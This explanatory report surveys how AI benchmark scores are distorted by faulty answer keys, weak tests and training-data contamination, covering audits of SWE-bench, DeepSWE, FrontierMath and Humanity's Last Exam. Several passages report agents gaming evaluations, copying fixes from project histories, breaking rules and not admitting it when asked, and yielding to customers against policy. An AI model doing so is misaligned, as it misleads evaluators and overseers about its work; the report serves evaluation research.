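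Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks and used an LLM to search some of the transcripts. On three benchmarks, agents had hit an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks, though some would presumably have failed anyway. The search also showed that a scaffold from the official tau-bench repository contained real test examples. They threw out the scaffold's results but had already paid for the runs.

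Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, used transcripts from tau-bench's airline tasks to find faulty tasks and to study how agents treated customers. Although GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores on the sound tasks, the transcripts showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when a simulated customer pressed for a refund or upgrade that company policy prohibited.

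Agents produce far more text than people can read, so evaluators often have an LLM read it first. CAISI began with broad criteria that flagged too many runs, had people check the flagged runs, and refined the criteria. Its LLM reviewers became more reliable when they were also given the intended solution. Some benchmarks include such checks in their grading. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that PaperBench searches its logs for forbidden web addresses and marks suspicious runs for review and possible disqualification.

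An LLM reviewer can make mistakes, just as an LLM judge can. Kirgis and colleagues answer that spotting a particular behaviour in a record is much easier than completing the task. Their argument is convincing for a visible action, such as downloading a published fix, but less so for a shortcut that resembles ordinary work. UK AISI has people as well as LLMs review transcripts for its published capability results. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models did not reliably admit to breaking the rules when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning, so reviewers need the record of what the agent did as well as its own account.

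Published transcripts also let outsiders recheck old scores. After users discovered that agents could find later fixes in SWE-bench's project histories, they were able to search the logs already on its website and assess how much this had affected the leaderboard.

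## Audits of answer keys and test code

An audit of a benchmark checks the questions, the answer key and the test code. The auditors choose which items to examine, and experts or AI agents then read each question, its key or tests, and often some attempted answers. If the reviewers disagree, someone takes a closer look and decides. The benchmark's owner can then repair or remove the faulty items and score the models again, which shows how much the faults affected the scores.

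The error rate an audit finds depends heavily on which questions it checks, because faulty questions are more common among those that models fail. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 50 of a test's 1,000 questions, and a model can answer 80% of all the questions correctly. The model will be marked wrong on about 190 of the 950 sound questions and on nearly all of the other 50. An auditor who checks only these roughly 240 failures will find a wrong key in about 21% of them, although the rate for the whole test is 5%.

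### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI chose its items in this way when it audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% turned out to have faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
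|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

These 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. The true share of faulty tasks could be higher because nobody reviewed the other 362. Impossible tests are probably rare among those tasks, since o3 passed them consistently, but lenient tests could be common, because a model can also pass consistently when the tests accept wrong solutions.

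OpenAI calls tests that demand one particular implementation "narrow", such as the pylint tests described earlier, which import a function named get_annotation. It calls tests that check features missing from the task description "wide", and its example comes from sympy, a Python library for mathematics. The sympy function nthroot_mod looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a given number a when divided by p. According to the task description, the function misses the solution x = 0, which exists when p divides a. The developers' original change also fixed two other problems, and the tests cover all three, so a model that fixes only the described problem fails.

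In 2024, three experts had already reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove these kinds of fault, which produced the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The later reviewers had the advantage of knowing which tasks a strong model kept failing.

The audit also helps explain why progress on the benchmark had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, the highest achievable score would be 83.6%.

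### Tests that accept wrong code

To find lenient tests, an auditor has to examine passing code or deliberately write incorrect code. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tried to produce incorrect patches that pass the tests, and succeeded on 28.5% of a sample of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The 16.4% figure from OpenAI's audit describes the opposite fault, tests that reject correct code, and one task can have both faults.

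A task that would accept a wrong patch affects scores only if a model submits one. Rajan therefore compared results from 134 submissions to the benchmark. Among tasks that people had rated as equally difficult, models scored about 14 percentage points higher on those with exploitable tests. If false passes caused the whole difference, they would add about 4 points to an overall score (0.285 × 14.1). But tasks with weak tests may also be easier in ways the ratings don't reflect. For instance, a small project may have both simple bugs and few tests. More submissions would not settle this, because every submission covers the same tasks.

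*SWE-ABS* (2026) instead strengthened the tests themselves. Adding tests that ran more of the code improved 198 tasks, and adding tests designed to catch deliberately altered solutions raised the number to 251. The researchers then sorted 100 patches that had passed the original tests and failed the new ones:

| Fault in the patch | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong logic that happened to work on the tested cases | 46% |
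| Main case fixed, related cases missed | 29% |
| Confusion between types of data, such as text and numbers | 13% |
| Failure at a limit, such as an empty input | 12% |

The kappa for agreement on this sorting was 0.67, so the exact shares are uncertain. These are faults in how the code works, but the maintainers in METR's studies also rejected working patches for their style or missing documentation, and better tests would not catch those problems.

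### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that it withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. An automated filter first examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. OpenAI then organised two reviews of the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents ran the tests and explored the project's code several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task.

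| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share of all tasks with weak tests as the main fault | 4.1% | 9.4% |

These percentages are shares of the whole public set, so they are not comparable with the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. They also count the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, although the filter probably missed some faults. The engineers could consult the automated analysis before choosing their final label, so the two reviews were not fully independent. However, the engineers had to form their own opinion first, and they were stricter than the agents.

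OpenAI reports that the best models' pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models can score above 70% even though about 30% of the tasks are counted as broken, because "broken" means only that the grade is unreliable, and many broken tasks can still be passed.

A score of 80.3% means 587 passes. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are sound, so a model with this score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests were the main fault in about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks with a different main fault, such as an overly strict test or a misleading description.

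A model can pass an overly strict test by guessing the details it requires. If the names of similar functions in a project all begin with "get_", a model that follows this convention may guess the expected name. A model may also remember the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned this parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. An agent may also find the fix during the test, as Claude Opus 4.8 often did in Cursor's experiment.

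Independent audits of SWE-Bench Pro differ on which fault is most common. One auditor had Claude examine 100 randomly chosen tasks and found lenient tests more often than any other problem. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an address. The same audit found a test that correct code would fail. In the software flipt, the operator for "is not one of" wrongly behaved like "is one of", and the benchmark uses tests from before the developers noticed the bug. Another audit, of the whole public set, estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or narrow tests.

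The first of these audits may differ from OpenAI's because the auditors searched differently. OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, where overly strict tests are easier to spot than lenient ones. A random sample avoids that bias, but this one covered 100 tasks and used one LLM as the reviewer, so its results are less reliable in other ways.

### DeepSWE and its graders

In May 2026, the startup Datacurve released DeepSWE, a rival benchmark of 113 software tasks, together with an audit of SWE-Bench Pro. As VentureBeat reports, Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, which gives 900 attempts per benchmark. An LLM analyser then judged whether each patch really solved the problem:

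| Disagreement with the tests | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed a patch that the analyser judged wrong | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Tests failed a patch that the analyser judged correct | 24% | 1.1% |

The analyser disagreed with about 32% of the verdicts on SWE-Bench Pro. This figure is the sum of the two rates, so both must be shares of all attempts, unlike the false-pass and false-fail rates used earlier, which are shares of wrong and correct answers respectively. If the analyser was right every time, the tests lowered the average score by about 15 points. The 32% counts verdicts on individual attempts, so it is not directly comparable to OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A broken task can still produce a correct verdict, for example when the model's patch is wrong anyway.

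Datacurve was promoting its own benchmark, DeepSWE, and had an interest in finding faults with the leading alternative, SWE-Bench Pro. According to AI Engineer (2026), the company also builds training data for coding models, and DeepSWE later replaced a SWE-Bench Pro component in a coding index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. An LLM, rather than human reviewers, assigned the verdicts. If it overlooked a bug that a test had caught, it would wrongly count the patch as a correct one that the tests rejected. The LLM rarely disagreed with the tests on DeepSWE, but that does not show it was right about SWE-Bench Pro. Datacurve published its data and the records of all attempts, so others can check the verdicts.

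Within days, Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran the reference solution for each DeepSWE task through that task's tests. The check took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar. All 113 solutions failed in the first run. Kim traced the failures to a software component missing from the rented computer and repeated the run. This time four solutions failed, and each failed again when tested alone. Datacurve's audit could have missed all four tasks, since a random sample of 30 out of 113 has a 29% chance of including none of them.

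Kim could not tell whether the cause was a broken task, a test that gives inconsistent results, or a change in the outside software that the task relies on. Two weeks later, *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) announced fixes for the last two kinds of problem on some tasks. The new version also grades each patch in a fresh environment, separate from the one where the agent worked. Ten configurations ran on both versions, including these five:

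| Model and effort setting | Original | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 70% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum | 58% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 56% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 32% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, medium | 28% | 37% |

The top of the ranking stayed the same, but Gemini 3.5 Flash overtook Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of these changes may be variation between runs, and the new environment may have contributed along with the repaired tests.

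### FrontierMath

After its original human review, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of FrontierMath problems contained errors. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that by October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems but assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A thorough human review followed, and the final figure was 42%.

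The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the details:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% |

Epoch AI corrected most of the flawed problems but removed seven of the 50 hardest. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that scores rose for all models while the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 took first place with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. If every error had caused the correct answer to be marked wrong, no model could have scored more than 57% on the original Tiers 1–3.

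In October 2025, before this review, Epoch AI combined 127 runs of various models and found that 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 had been solved in at least one run. It guessed that further runs would raise this to at most 70%, assumed that 10% of the problems were faulty, and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time. The review left only 57% of the problems in these tiers unchanged, so many of those that seemed too hard may have had wrong answer keys. The match with the 57% that models had solved is probably partly a coincidence, since a model can sometimes give the expected answer to a faulty problem.

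Epoch also picked ten unsolved problems and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each, but it solved none of them. Epoch took this as evidence that extra tries would not uncover many more solutions. A wrong answer key would have produced the same result, because correct answers would have been marked wrong. A problem that stays unsolved after a hundred tries is therefore worth auditing, particularly if the model keeps giving the same answer.

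Keeping the FrontierMath problems private probably delayed the discovery of their errors. Few people outside Epoch and OpenAI, which has access to part of the set, could check more than the twelve published problems. DeepSWE was public, and Kim found faults in it within a week. But publication does not guarantee a quick audit. SWE-bench Verified had been public for a year and a half before OpenAI published its findings, although others had already documented some of the faults. Kim's check was also unusually easy because a computer could run it. Checking a FrontierMath problem can take a specialist hours or days, so outsiders might have found only a few of the errors even with full access.

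Better models probably helped more than wider access would have. OpenAI says this about its own audits, in which agents could inspect tests and edge cases at a scale that would previously have been too expensive. The owner of a private test can use such agents without publishing anything. But outsiders then have to trust the owner to look for errors and report them, as Epoch did here.

### Humanity's Last Exam

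Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions across many subjects, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an early audit by FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI research tools. FutureHouse used an AI agent and subject experts to check the answers to 321 chemistry and biology questions against the scientific literature. The literature directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's makers then did their own check and estimated an error rate of 18%.

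Ríos attributes the errors largely to how the makers selected questions. They accepted a question only if leading models failed it, and a model is almost certain to fail a question with a wrong key. The selection rule therefore favoured faulty questions, as an audit of failures does. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers then spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. By contrast, people spent an average of three hours reviewing each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, Gabor notes in *Every Benchmark is Broken*.

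In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the official explanation, and several models attempted the question eight times. A second group of experts then made the decision. Where a question seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and the experts chose one or combined them.

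| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct as published | 668 | 27% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The 46% overstates the effect on scores, because some revisions changed only the explanation, which graders do not use. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30.1 points on questions whose wording or answer was revised and 7.9 points on the full text-only set, so those questions must make up about 26% of that set.

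One revised question concerns speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model. A draft model proposes each token, and the target model accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two models' probabilities for that token, capped at 1. The task is to find what share of tokens the target accepts if both are the same model. The ratio is then always 1, so the target accepts every token. The original key gave a lower share because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware, which are unrelated to the method.

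Zhai and colleagues tested eight models before and after the corrections, using the average of five runs, and list the scores of seven:

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Revised questions, before | Revised questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
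| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

After the corrections, most models did better on the revised questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 52.5% on the revised questions and about 40% on the others. Wrong keys may have let some relatively easy questions into the exam, which would explain the gap. However, the reviewers also used models to suggest and test corrections, so the new keys may favour answers that models tend to give. The other questions also include many of the uncertain ones, and any errors remaining in those would lower the scores. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained no more than most of its rivals.

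Auditors can also use the models' stated confidence to find errors. The models often gave high confidence to answers that the original keys marked wrong, and the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank sharply after the corrections. An auditor with little time could therefore start with the questions where high-confidence answers differ from the key.

The exam's makers have since released a refined version, HLE-Diamond, with 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns against comparing HLE-Diamond scores with those from the original exam. Artificial Analysis previously used 2,158 text-only questions, while the new set includes 272 with images. Models that cannot read images must answer those questions from the text alone. The smaller set also increases sampling noise, raising the standard error for a score near 50% from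 1.1 points to 1.6. That increase is small compared with the effect of the errors removed, which had shifted scores by about 8 points or more.

### Effects on scores and rankings

Wrong answer keys and impossible tests cap scores. If 42% of a test is unsolvable as graded, two models that can solve 90% and 80% of the sound problems will score 52% and 46%, closer together but in the same order. Similarly, corrections to FrontierMath and the full set of Humanity's Last Exam raised every score and hardly changed the ranking. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that more robust grading in several of its tests raised scores slightly and left the rankings largely unchanged.

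Lenient tests inflate scores, especially for weaker models, because those models submit more wrong answers. If the tests accept 10% of wrong patches, a model with a true score of 30% gains seven percentage points and one with a true score of 80% gains two.

An error changes the ranking of models only if it affects some models more than others. GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first on the revised questions of Humanity's Last Exam, though its rank on the full set did not change. Access to published solutions can have a larger effect. VentureBeat reports that in Datacurve's sample from SWE-Bench Pro, about 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's passes and 25% of Claude Opus 4.6's came from copying the fix out of the project history, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this.

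Such differences matter most near the top of a leaderboard. By the engineers' count, a model that passed every sound task in SWE-Bench Pro and no broken ones would score 66%. If two models score 78% and 80%, at least 12 points of each score come from broken tasks, and the higher-scoring model may only be better at guessing unstated requirements or recalling the original fix.

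## Experiments on how contamination raises scores

Researchers can measure the effect of contamination by training a model on some test questions and comparing its accuracy on those with its accuracy on similar questions left out of training. In such experiments the gain ranged from nothing to more than 50 percentage points. It grew with the number of copies of the questions in the training data and faded when training continued on new text. Outsiders rarely know how many copies a commercial model was trained on, so these experiments are of limited use for estimating how much contamination has raised any published score.

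### How test questions reach training data

Developers train models on text from the web, which includes public benchmarks. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how new benchmarks quickly spread to copied repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets. A developer that blocks a benchmark's own page can still collect its questions elsewhere. Benchmarks built from open-source projects are exposed from the start, because many developers train on the same projects, including the code that fixes each bug.

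*Excess Separability* (2026) lists several kinds of leak as well as exact copies, including reworded questions, the documents that questions came from, and later discussions of the benchmark. Each can help a model in a different way. For example, a forum post may explain the trick behind a problem without quoting it. Answers can also pass from one model to another through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another.

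Testers can leak questions themselves by typing them into a chat service, since the company receives each question along with any correction the tester adds. If the service's terms allow training on conversations, the question may end up in a later model's training data. These leaks leave no public trace, and none of the experiments below measured them.

Even careful developers can contaminate their training data by accident. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, published its training data and had filtered it for test questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, still found that the data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had reported scores on that benchmark and has since fixed the error. Few other developers publish enough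 data for anyone to find such a mistake.

### Inserting test questions on purpose

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. Some questions appeared 4 times, others appeared up to 144 times, and 10,000 never appeared. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts), a ratio called the Chinchilla amount after the model whose developers recommended it in 2022.

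| Parameters | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies added 6 points for the smallest model and 16 for the largest. In preliminary tests, a single copy often changed accuracy by only one or two points, which was within the margin of error.

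Most current models are trained on much more text than the Chinchilla amount, which weakens the effect of contamination. For the 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount but gave no measurable gain at 15 times. In another run, the researchers inserted all the copies early and then continued with new text. After five more Chinchilla amounts, even 144 copies gave no measurable advantage. When they instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, some of the advantage remained, so forgetting seems to require new text.

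*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on seven times the Chinchilla amount of data. Four copies added about 1 point and 144 copies added 19, compared with 16 and 43 points for the 1.6-billion-parameter model in the table. The two models also differ in design and training text, so longer training may not explain the whole difference.

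The timing of a leak also matters, because the effect of a leak near the end of training has less time to fade. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B, and inserted four copies of four benchmarks into its training data. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points.

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, found a similar pattern in translation. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference. When the training data contained both the test sentences and their translations, scores rose by up to about 9 points for a model with 1 billion parameters and up to 30 for one with 8 billion. Including only the sentences or only the translations had little consistent effect. Inserting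 the copies all at once made scores spike and then partly fall back, while spreading them evenly through training left the largest lasting gain. An accidental leak would probably be spread out too, since developers usually shuffle their data.

Both translation models were trained on the same 325 billion tokens, which is about 325 tokens per parameter for the small model and 41 for the large one. The large model's greater gain may be partly due to this difference.

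A contaminated model can get a multiple-choice question right by favouring the correct option only slightly, but to recite a memorised solution it has to reproduce hundreds of tokens. If it picks each token correctly with probability 0.99, it completes a 100-token solution about 37% of the time and a 400-token solution less than 2% of the time.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) inserted up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a competition mathematics test, into the training data of models with 34 to 344 million parameters. Ten copies or fewer had almost no effect on scores, but at around 100 copies scores jumped close to the maximum. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, undid much of the gain. For models that had seen 1,000 copies, raising it from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of up to 40.

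When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to practically zero. They conclude that the models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics. However, the uncontaminated models also scored practically zero, so the contaminated models may have been too weak to learn anything general from the test questions, as a more capable model might.

### Reworded copies

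Spiesberger and colleagues found signs of such learning in larger models. They looked for training examples that were worded differently from a test question but would still teach a model to solve it. In a sample of Olmo 3's training data, they found at least one such example for every question in the basic programming test MBPP and for 76% of the problems in a test from the competition site CodeForces. They searched only 1% of the early training data, and their LLM judge missed some matches, so the true numbers are probably higher.

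They then trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both that half and the half it had not seen. Reworded copies raised accuracy as much as exact ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had written worked solutions for the training examples, so Olmo 3 may have learned a method for this type of puzzle.

In a more realistic test, the 10,000 training examples included four reworded copies of each question in one half of MuSR, a rate based on the matches for MBPP. Three models trained on these examples scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than versions trained without the copies. The effect under realistic conditions is less certain because the copies of the 125 questions made up 5% of the training examples, and the models went through the set up to ten times. In addition, more than half of Olmo 3's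 11-point gap arose because the version trained without the copies got worse during training.

The effect also varied from test to test. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles did not help, and one kind of rewording lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Training on reworded MBPP questions raised the score on a different programming test, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%, which looks like a real improvement in programming. Training on reworded MuSR questions did not raise the score on a related test, but Olmo 3 was already close to guessing on that test.

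If unseen questions gain as much as seen ones, comparing the two will not reveal the leak. The score correctly shows that the model can solve this type of question, and it misleads only readers who take it as a measure of general reasoning.

### Why closing the gap is not enough

Some researchers try to suppress memorised answers while a contaminated model is responding, which would save them from writing a new test. They usually judge success by whether the model's average score returns to that of a clean version. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the averages can match even when results on individual questions differ. For example, a clean model might solve each of two questions half the time, while the treated model solves the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Both models average 50%, but the treated model's success rate on each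 question is still 40 percentage points away from the clean model's.

To test this on real models, Hou and colleagues trained clean versions of three open models and then contaminated them with 660 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question to estimate how often each version solved it. These are the results for Llama-2, in percentage points averaged over all questions:

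| Treatment | Inflation left | Ability lost | Gap in average score | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 2.8 | 32.4 | 37.9 |
| LNE-blocking | 10.4 | 8.4 | 2.1 | 18.8 |
| RailCap | 12.1 | 4.2 | 7.9 | 16.3 |

The gap is the difference between inflation and lost ability, and the total error is their sum. LNE-blocking, an earlier method, estimates how contaminated each question is and suppresses the answer accordingly. It reduced the gap to almost zero, mainly because inflation and lost ability cancelled out. RailCap, the researchers' own method, acts whenever an answer returns to the model's single most likely path. It lowers the probability of the next token on that path to that of the second most likely token.

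A treatment that made the model fail every question would have a total error of only 21.9 points, because the clean Llama-2 model rarely solved most of the questions. Hou and colleagues therefore group questions by how often the clean model solves them and give each group equal weight. By this measure, failing every question gives the worst result, 49.0, compared with 29.3 for LNE-blocking and 19.1 for RailCap. Sampling noise also keeps the measured error above zero, since two batches of answers from the same clean model differed by an average of 4.1 points per question.

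Even the best treatment left large errors on individual questions. Outsiders also could not run this check on a commercial model because they would need a clean version for comparison.

### Asking models to recite SWE-bench Verified

In its February 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI looked for contamination by trying to get models to repeat the test material. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's description, original fix and tests, and 15 turns to try different prompts and strategies. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the information itself, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

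All three models reproduced some original fixes or details of task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash Preview received only a task's ID and returned the description and the fix almost word for word, including the new pattern for checking usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code. GPT-5.2 received a short hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. A good programmer could have guessed most of the fix from that hint, but GPT-5.2 also included the original's check for a missing password.

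Such precise details are strong evidence that the models had seen this material in training, but they do not show how much this raised their scores. A model may recite a fix for a bug it could have repaired anyway, or be unable to recite a fix that still influenced its solution. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that each model could recite, or compare scores on recited tasks with scores on similar tasks that the models could not recite.

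If memory explained all 31 of the nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, it would account for 6.2 points of the model's score. The true effect could be smaller, because some of the solutions may have been good guesses, or larger, because memory may also have helped on other tasks. OpenAI ran the same probe on SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

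Anthropic examined the submitted solutions instead. *Benchmark Contamination*, a page of third-party notes on the company's report about Claude Mythos Preview, says that a Claude model compared each patch with the original fix and estimated the probability that the patch came from memory. Identical code or comments raised the estimate, unless any competent programmer would have written the same thing. According to a companion page, *swe bench*, Anthropic concluded that contamination did not explain the new model's improvement. The comparison can miss a remembered idea that the tested model expressed in new code.

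### Other detection methods and their limits

The most direct method is to search the training data for text that overlaps with the test. GPT-3's developers looked for shared sequences of 13 words. Such a search would find an exact copy of the earlier question about boxes of rolls, but not this version: "A bakery sold six boxes with three rolls in each. What was the total number of rolls?"

Spiesberger and colleagues applied the published filters of several developers to the reworded matches they had confirmed. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces matches, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of them and 0.6% of the MBPP matches. Developers designed most of these filters to find copied text, so their poor results on reworded text are not surprising. A statement such as "we removed overlapping text" therefore gives little assurance that reworded questions were removed.

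Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, but they can try membership inference, which uses the model's behaviour to guess whether a particular text was in that data. The simplest version checks whether the text is unusually predictable to the model. But some text is predictable to any model, and *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that large models are usually trained on their data only once, which leaves a faint signal.

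A 2026 competition tested how well methods can detect whether a file of computer code was in a model's training data. Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report*, gave entrants files that the open model StarCoder2 was trained on and files that it was not. They kept only files that a simple word-based classifier had sorted wrongly, so that entrants could not rely on differences in vocabulary. They ranked methods by AUC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen training file higher than a randomly chosen file from outside the training data. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

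The winning method scored 0.77 on StarCoder2 and 0.75 on Mellum, a model that entrants had not worked with. The other methods scored between 0.56 and 0.61. The winning method therefore put about a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order. Only two teams submitted systems, so a larger competition might have produced better ones. The winning method needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies do not give outsiders when a model is closed.

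Another test uses the order of the questions. A model that never saw a benchmark file should not predict the published order better than any other order. Four questions can be arranged in 24 orders, so the published one would rank first by chance only once in 24 times. With a long file, the test can provide very strong evidence that the model saw the file. But *Excess Separability* notes that the test cannot detect reworded questions or questions that leaked one at a time.

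Benchmark authors can prepare for later contamination checks by adding a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, to every file. Developers can then exclude any document that contains the string, and OpenAI urges them to do so strictly. If a model can complete the string, it was almost certainly trained on a document that contained it. The method fails when someone copies the questions without the string. The string may also appear too rarely in the training data for the model to reproduce it. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that strings made of rare tokens were the easiest to detect, and that 16 copies of a string doubled their measure of the risk compared with one copy.

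If a model does much better on problems published before its training data ends than on later ones, contamination may be the cause, but the later problems may also be harder. A second model, whose training data ends before either group was published, can help separate the two causes. Suppose the first model scores 70% on the older problems and 55% on the newer ones, while the second scores 50% and 42%. The second model cannot have seen either group, so its 8-point drop suggests that the newer problems are harder. The other 7 points of the first model's 15-point drop may come from contamination.

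*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) largely avoids old material by using newly published text, such as news, fiction, scientific papers and code, in every evaluation. The score measures how well a model predicts the text, expressed as the size to which its predictions could compress it. A score of 10% means the text would take up a tenth of its original space. The July 2026 version tested 80 models on 7,000 samples. The evaluation does not compare results before and after a cutoff, so it cannot show how much contamination raised older scores. New publications may also contain copies of older text, and each version becomes training material as it ages.

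### Comparison with a freshly written twin

A twin test consists of new questions that resemble those of a public test as closely as possible. If a model scores lower on the twin, it may have been trained on the original, but the new questions may also be harder or cover different subjects, or the scores may differ by chance.

In an early example from image recognition, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, which they attributed mainly to slightly harder images. They had expected to find that years of tuning models to the same test had inflated the scores, but gains in accuracy on the old test came with even larger gains on the new one, which tuning doesn't easily explain.

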